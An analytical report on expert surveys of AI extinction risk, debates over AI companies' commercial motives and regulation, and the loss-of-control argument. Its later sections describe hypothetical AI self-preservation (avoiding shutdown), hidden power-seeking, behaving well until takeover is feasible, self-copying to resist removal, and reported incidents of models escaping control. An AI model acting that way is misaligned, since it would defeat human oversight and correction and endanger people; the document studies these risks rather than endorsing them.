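This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the median. It is weaker evidence that they didn't inflate the mean or the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent, because those figures depend more on the worried minority. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent. They may have learned something that others had not, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

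The opinions of people who did not respond are unknown, but AI Impacts compared their backgrounds with those of respondents and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, by a smaller margin. Those who did respond tended to give higher risk figures, so their underrepresentation would make the survey understate the worry. AI Impacts gives the London survey's response rate as 4 percent, so anyone who dismisses the 5 percent median because too few people replied should be at least as suspicious of the London survey's 3 percent.

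The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In the AI Impacts results, the median and mean probability estimates are higher for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI than for extinction or disempowerment through AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because the second includes it. Different people answered the two versions, but the groups are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The more specific wording probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which is a well-known source of error in judging probabilities.

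Forecasts of when AI will overtake people are even more sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are about 70 years apart. The answer format also mattered. On the task question, forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years when people were given a probability and asked for a year, but in 34 years when they were given a year and asked for a probability.

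An extreme case comes from a related study by Ezra Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt their own results. The study asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI, and gave some of them the odds of various rare events as examples. Those who saw the examples gave far lower estimates, and the results from different ways of asking differed by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, and that the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because having thought about AI is different from having just been reminded how small a probability can be. Only a survey that gave researchers the same examples could show how far their 5 percent estimate would fall.

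### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and their familiarity with ideas from machine learning and AI safety.

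Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that an off switch will always work and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents disagreed especially sharply about whether an off switch will always work. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

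Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about the ideas of AI safety. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, which is a basic argument for the risk they were judging. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of it. This conflicts with the detailed results, where 37 percent knew at least a little about it and 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

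Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But some researchers may never have read about AI safety because they found the premise unconvincing, and a one-time survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so the averages for this group are rough.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including seven current and four former employees of frontier developers. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself.

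Staff at the frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside the labs remember objections from two and four years ago that turned out to be false. A doctoral student said that academics who raise such scenarios risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics answered that the labs have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Several company researchers admitted that strong believers are the ones who leave universities to join the companies.

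The count of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people, found partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and partly through interviewees' suggestions, and most of those who accepted were presumably already interested in the subject. The split between companies and universities is more informative because it appeared even within this interested group. People closer to the newest systems tended to expect faster progress, but the interviews can't show whether they have better evidence or are influenced by more enthusiastic colleagues.

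### Safety specialists and forecasters

Selection has an even larger effect among people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in that field and in AI safety, surveyed its attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. That median is five times the AI Impacts median for a similar outcome. The attendees have probably studied the arguments for longer than anyone else. They have also chosen careers that would make much less sense if the risk were tiny, so it is impossible to separate the effects of expertise and selection on their answers.

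Superforecasters are selected for their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the term mainly for people who ranked in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated existential risks and spent months trying to persuade each other, but the two groups still disagreed. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

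Participants disagreed much more than the medians show. Seven gave a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts (computer scientists, people from industry, economists and policy think tank staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The results in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, collected in May and June 2026, concern a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, not extinction.

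The panel considered such a catastrophe more likely if AI advances quickly. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance that AI will directly cause one by 2100 if it is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to rapid progress leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before a tenth of humanity died.

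Combining the 2 and the 10 percent into one overall figure requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. In 2025, the institute reported that the average expert gave it a 23 percent chance by 2030. A reader then pointed out, in the discussion below *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that the survey had actually asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. An expert could answer 23 percent to that question while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. The institute corrected its report.

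In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 percent that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public. The superforecasters' low figure for extinction in the 2022 tournament therefore probably reflected doubt that a disaster could kill everyone, more than general confidence in the technology.

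The following table compares the groups' medians. The outcomes differ, so only rows with the same outcome can be compared directly.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
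| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

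### Opinion on slowing down, inside and outside the field

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose slower progress, 38 percent chose faster and 27 percent chose the current speed. But 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

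Opinion may have shifted since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A shift would not be surprising after the events of 2026, but the percentage alone is weak evidence of one. The same rise could appear without anyone changing their mind if the new survey reached more safety researchers, or asked about frontier companies instead of global progress.

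People outside AI research are worried too, though surveys usually ask them different questions. In the spring of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed US national security practitioners. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that nearly half of them had worked at the Department of Defense. The survey asked them to compare the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent put the probability at or above that threshold. They answered before the year's widely reported incidents in which frontier models escaped control. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the period to 2035, and only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts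 to keep up with AI.

In an often-quoted poll at a Yale summit in June 2023, 42 percent of 119 chief executives said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most of them ran companies that use AI rather than build it, so the poll shows how far the fear had spread in business that summer, not what AI developers knew. Saying that AI has the potential to do this also implies no particular probability.

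In an October poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow the technology down but not stop it.

### How well these groups predict

No one has a track record of predicting human extinction, but AI researchers have one for predicting AI progress, and at least one of their forecasts was far off. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated that it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI-assisted proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, arrived in November 2026. This was about 24 years ahead of the forecast, though the proof may not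 meet the survey's exact terms, which asked for a solution without further human input.

One miss among the survey's 39 tasks doesn't prove a general bias, but the newer panel also suggests one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. If fast progress adds to the danger, as the panel believes, then people who underestimate progress will tend to underestimate the danger too. But this affects only part of the estimate, because someone can be badly wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right about whether it would turn against people.

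The superforecasters have predicted geopolitical events skillfully over several years, but they got answers to those questions soon enough to learn from their mistakes. They get no such feedback on a forecast about 2100, so it is hard to say how much more weight their estimate of 0.38 percent deserves than the specialists' 3 percent.

Grace regards her respondents' numbers as rough guesses that should prompt more careful study. She argues that they are still worth having, because people used to assume that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and thousands of answers have shown that this is false. The numbers do not provide a single best estimate, and neither would averaging across all these groups, because the average would depend mostly on how many safety specialists, ordinary researchers and superforecasters the pollster invited.

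## Whether commercial interest discredits the warnings

Most people who have seen unreleased AI models work for the companies that sell them, so they have a commercial stake in what they warn about. Critics accuse them of using the warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, to seek rules that shut out competitors, and to draw attention away from the harm AI already does. A company could be guilty of only one of these, and each motive would lead it to behave differently.

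### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applied the term to the September warnings. Seymour argues that a machine that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, so anyone who warns about it is also telling investors that it deserves an enormous share of society's money. *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) had called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in April. Olson thought that existential risk had gone out of fashion and that Altman and his peers now preferred to warn about jobs, but warnings of extinction returned within five months.

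The timing looks bad for Anthropic. *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in June that the company had suggested a slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public. Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and Anthropic went public on 19 November. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) contrasted the company's "pious claims" about averting an AI apocalypse with its "trillion-dollar IPO". The stock soared on 30 November, the day Amodei published his proposals for federal legislation (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*).

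If the warnings worked as advertising, they should raise share prices, but the record is mixed. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) noted that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. But share prices can move over a few days for many other reasons.

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay going public. The offering shows that Amodei didn't see the danger as a reason to stop raising money. He could still believe in the danger, since someone who thinks careful companies must stay in front would need the money too. The offering gives more reason to doubt Anthropic's later statements about safety than its earlier ones, because the company now has outside shareholders who may lose money if it slows down.

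Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. On this view, a warning can be both honest and good publicity. That is probably right, but it means the charge has little bearing on whether the warning is true.

### Rules that keep competitors out

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, criticised Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had gone further in September, suggesting that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so staging his resignation would have cost him those shares.

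Sacks opposes new rules, but people who want them share some of his suspicion. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

A company trying to shut out competitors would support rules that cost small firms more than they cost the company itself. The laws these companies have supported mostly don't do that. Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory independent testing (Quartz, 2026) covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, far more than a small start-up could afford. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires outside audits of only the largest developers. However, Transformer's *The campaign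 to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from the endorsements that the companies don't expect compliance to be burdensome.

Such a company would also want limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they compete with its paid service. In July, 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI among the signatories, but not Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning them. It did ask for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A crackdown would hinder the Chinese developers that worry Amodei, but it would also protect Anthropic's revenue, so it is hard to tell from the request which motive mattered more.

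Anthropic has also taken positions that much of its industry dislikes. In June 2025 Amodei argued against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In 2026 the company broke with other technology firms over a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports. It also gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules, while Leading the Future, a political fund with billionaire backers, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

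The industry's lobbying on its own obligations looks more conventional. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them.

Bolt (2026) argues in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks exposed the companies by daring them to slow down without waiting for the government. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so a cynical leader and a sincere one would both refuse. A fairer test of sincerity is whether companies take voluntary steps that don't sacrifice their lead. Anthropic has taken at least one, by giving embedded evaluators access before any law required it.

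Karpf doubts that such evaluators would be a real check. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can fine the bank. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would either draw a salary comparable to the staff's, paid for by people invested in the company, or earn a fraction of that and eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited. In November Amodei proposed putting embedded evaluators into law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A legal requirement would answer Karpf's point about enforcement but not his point about pay.

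### The bill Anthropic circulated

The best evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress is a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the bill's conditions for blocking a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

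Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the details worse. The court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

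The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and given the Commerce Department no power to set its own standards. Congress would have had to pass another law to tighten the rules. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put only some of the company's ideas into legal language, and that the pacing proposals were too new to include. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. Hashim does say that the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures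 and automated AI research are better than those in the main bill before Congress.

The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's version of the charge, since audits that cheap would hardly keep a competitor out. It would mainly have protected frontier developers, including Anthropic, from the government. Hashim attributes this to the company's own experience as a target of the Trump administration. The draft better supports Karpf's version. A month before the leak, he predicted that Amodei's proposals would be open to revision whenever they got in Anthropic's way.

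Some safety advocates had already complained that Anthropic asked for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected to Amodei's plan to start with transparency rules and add binding rules later. California did not pass its fairly light transparency law until September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the danger might be a year or two away, a plan that relies on Congress moving much faster is risky.

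The November proposals are much tougher. They include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, and government power to block training or releases. If the wait applies equally to every company, it also preserves their order, which benefits whoever is ahead. But the blocking power would apply to Anthropic too, and in the October draft that power came with conditions. Amodei made these proposals after weeks of public criticism, so they may reflect pressure as much as conviction.

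### Present harms

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is convenient for them because it lets them avoid answering for harm that AI already does. The timing also looked suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

If this is right, companies should resist rules on present harms while they talk about extinction, and the public should lose interest in those harms. There is some evidence of the resistance. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are helping states write rules for chatbots while seeking exemptions for some key products. But this is ordinary lobbying, which would work just as well without any talk of extinction. Anthropic's draft bill, despite its faults, left state child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

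There is less evidence that the public has lost interest. Lennard's own examples are evidence against this, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew in the same months as the warnings, though it might have grown faster without them. Legislators have limited time, and a bill about bioweapons and runaway models does nothing about a polluting data centre, but that is a reason to write a second bill, whether or not the warnings are true.

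### Warnings from people with less to gain

Some of the warnings are older than the companies. Altman published his ten months before he helped found OpenAI, and Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so nobody can have invented these fears to sell ChatGPT or Claude. But the early warnings were not entirely disinterested. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

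Academics such as Hinton and Bengio have less at stake. They gain attention from their warnings, but neither runs a frontier developer. In an October interview with Transformer, the newsletter that published Hashim's article, Bengio advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies, which does not promote the industry. Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did.

A commercial motive also doesn't make a claim false. If it did, the reassurances would be discredited along with the warnings, since Jensen Huang, who thinks no new laws are necessary, sells the chips used for AI.

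### Building what might be fatal

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the obvious objection in its title. Amodei kept building AI after estimating a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, so it seems he either did not believe the estimate or did not mind the risk. Wong (2026), in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, described a company that shouts about the dangers of AI but can't quite bring itself to slow down.

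The usual defence is that others will build the technology anyway, so careful people should lead. It needs four premises:

- Somebody else would build equally dangerous systems at about the same time.
- This company is more careful than the ones that would take its place.
- Its care changes the outcome, through its own models or through its influence on other companies.
- Its presence does not speed up the race so much that the benefit disappears.

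Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the company stays out. If it joins, its good example lowers the risk by 5 points, but the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises it by 3. The risk falls to 18 percent, so the company should join, and its founders can do so without contradicting themselves even though they think the work could end in catastrophe. If the extra competition adds 8 points, the risk rises to 23 percent and they should stay out. The dispute is about the size of these two effects, and nobody has measured either.

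Amodei says "Race to the Top" describes how careful practices spread among AI companies, not a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. A company publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and its good practices attract employees whom its rivals want. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

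He admits that although the leading company has the most influence over others, being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is his assessment of his own company. The political part of the strategy has a less flattering record. Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI would give it enough influence in Washington to press for adequate rules, and the October draft is what it put forward there.

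Every AI company can argue that others will build the technology anyway, so a more careful company should build it too. OpenAI's founders used this argument against DeepMind, and Amodei left OpenAI to start another company that would be more careful. Coxon complained that Anthropic raced because it thought itself the only responsible lab. Each new company gives the others one more rival to outrun, so the claim that others will build it anyway becomes true partly because so many people act on it. One company may still be more careful than the rest, but outsiders can't tell which from the companies' own claims.

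The defence also gives no reason to resist a rule that binds everyone, because under such a rule the others would not go ahead. Anyone who sincerely believes it should want strong binding rules, and Amodei's November proposals fit that position much better than the October draft does. He still rejects a pause, citing his worry about authoritarian states, AI's great benefits and his belief that safe development is possible. Even if all four premises hold, nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk whether they accept it.

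### How much the testimony is worth

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had things looked safe. Suppose a company head would warn the public with probability *q* if what they see inside the company is alarming, and with probability *r* if it isn't. Hearing the warning should multiply a listener's odds that things are alarming by *q*/*r*. If *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.2, the odds rise fourfold, and a listener who started at 5 percent should move to about 17 percent. If the company profits from fear, *r* might be 0.6, and the same listener should move only to about 6.6 percent. A commercial motive weakens the evidence, but a warning would be reassuring only if leaders were more likely to give one when things looked safe.

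Additional warnings add less evidence than they seem to, and far less than independent ones would. The people who warn have often worked together, read the same arguments and examined the same models, and reporters seek them out because they warn.

Commercial interest does little to discredit statements that hurt the speaker or that others can check. When Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, he was describing a failure in his own field at his own company. Outsiders can test Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research against the pace of new models. Company leaders have much less of an advantage over outsiders in estimating the probability of extinction. They know what this year's unreleased models can do, but the estimates concern systems that nobody has built yet. Their estimates deserve about as much weight as those of an academic who has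 studied the same arguments and owns no shares.

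## The arguments for extinction risk and the objections to them

Company leaders and academics who warn of extinction draw on the same few arguments, some of them decades old. The most fully developed one concerns loss of control. It has five premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the aims that their developers intended.
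3. Power and self-preservation are useful for many different aims, so a system with the wrong aims has a reason to seek both.
4. People fail to correct such systems before they have gained a great deal of power.
5. The systems keep that power permanently.

### How the loss-of-control argument works

Planning matters because power is of little use to a system that only answers questions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith expects companies to want such systems because many jobs require planning.

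The training failures seen in the racing program and the coin-collecting agent would be far more dangerous in a system like this. Thorstad (2026) quotes an extreme example from Stuart Russell in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone several tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

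The premise about power is instrumental convergence, the idea that most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with. Bostrom argued in 2012 that a few sub-goals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can work out that this would stop it from fetching the coffee. Money, computing power and influence would also help with many different goals.

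This would make an AI failure unlike other industrial accidents. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or plan how to defeat the people cleaning it up.

Attempts to correct misaligned AI could fail for several reasons. A misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for years because trying to seize power early would expose it. Safer systems may cost more or do less, so careful companies could fall behind careless ones. A system might also make so many copies of itself that removing it would require shutting down the internet. A compromise in which humans and systems with long-term aims shared power might not last, because those systems would still have reasons to increase their power.

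Even if all five premises hold, they lead only to permanent disempowerment. Extinction would also require the system to kill everyone instead of ignoring them. It might do so to stop survivors from fighting back or building a rival AI, or as a side effect of using up the land and energy that people need to live. If the system controlled the planet, keeping some people alive would take very little of its resources, so even a slight concern for human life might prevent extinction, but nobody knows whether it would have that concern.

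### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith turned his version of the argument into a calculation by estimating how likely each of its six premises was to come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most jobs |
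| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training hard against visible power-seeking may work |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | The world may respond in time |
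| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5 percent.

Doubling any one factor doubles the result. Raising the alignment premise from 40 to 80 percent gives about 10 percent, and also raising the premise about growth into full disempowerment to 80 percent gives about 21 percent. Lowering the alignment premise to 10 percent reduces the result to 1.3 percent. After the progress of the past five years, 65 percent looks too low for the first premise, but raising it to 95 percent only brings the result to 7.5 percent. The premises about alignment and correction matter more because their probabilities could change the most.

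In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He regarded the product of the six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six being true.

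### Whether multiplying steps biases the answer

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this method produces numbers that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to sound reasonable assign each uncertain step a probability near 50 percent, so a six-step argument gives about 1 in 64 and a three-step argument about 1 in 8, whatever the subject. He calls this the "multi-stage fallacy".

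Steps can also be correlated. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance and are independent, both happen 25 percent of the time. If both depend entirely on the same fact, such as whether governments are competent, both happen 50 percent of the time. Carlsmith's probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which allows for correlation in principle, but people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if those steps had happened.

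Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. For example, anyone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should have to multiply the probabilities of the parts. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument into as many parts as it actually has.

Carlsmith and Soares each tried the argument in three steps and in six, and their results suggest that the number of steps isn't the main problem. Carlsmith got about 5 percent both times, though he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six. Soares got 77 percent from three steps and 69 from six. The extra steps may have lowered Soares's estimate by eight points, but the two men are about 70 points apart, mostly because they disagree about the premises. Soares put the alignment premise at 90 percent, for instance, and Carlsmith put it at 40.

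They also disagreed about warnings. Soares thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a useful warning was unlikely. He also expected society to waste any warning it got, as he thought it was wasting the lesson of COVID-19. Carlsmith thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and even threats of war. The events of 2026 slightly support Carlsmith's view, since an attack that did almost no economic damage helped to persuade Amodei to call for slower development. Soares could answer that calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

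### The case for near-certain extinction

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, the systems will end up with aims that nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food. The result was a taste for sweetness that people now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy, which an observer of early humans could hardly have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence trained to be helpful would end up with preferences just as hard to predict, and that happy, free humans would almost never be the best way to satisfy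 those preferences. People would then die because they were a possible threat, or because the machines' expansion made the planet uninhabitable.

They are so confident partly because they think developers will get only one try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but AI developers can only practise on systems too weak to take over. Their methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, because if those methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them.

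The evolution analogy is weaker than it looks because, as Carlsmith observes, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people control much of how they build AI. Developers can check an AI for wrong aims and change its training when they find them. This makes wildly wrong aims less likely, but it doesn't help with wrong aims that developers fail to detect.

### Amodei's more moderate case

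In his January essay, Amodei accepted much of this. He compared the systems he had in mind to a country of 50 million geniuses who work ten times as fast as everyone else. He thought such a country would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. AI systems have no bodies, but they could control robots or act through people, just as people already get a lot done through others they have never met. Amodei therefore thought the question was whether AI systems would choose to take over.

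He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and assume that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text, and that later training seems mostly to select among them. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone.

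Amodei's own argument is that models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and some destructive, and that a few of these could threaten humanity as models become more capable. The argument doesn't depend on any one scenario. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk, but neither inevitable nor even probable on theoretical grounds.

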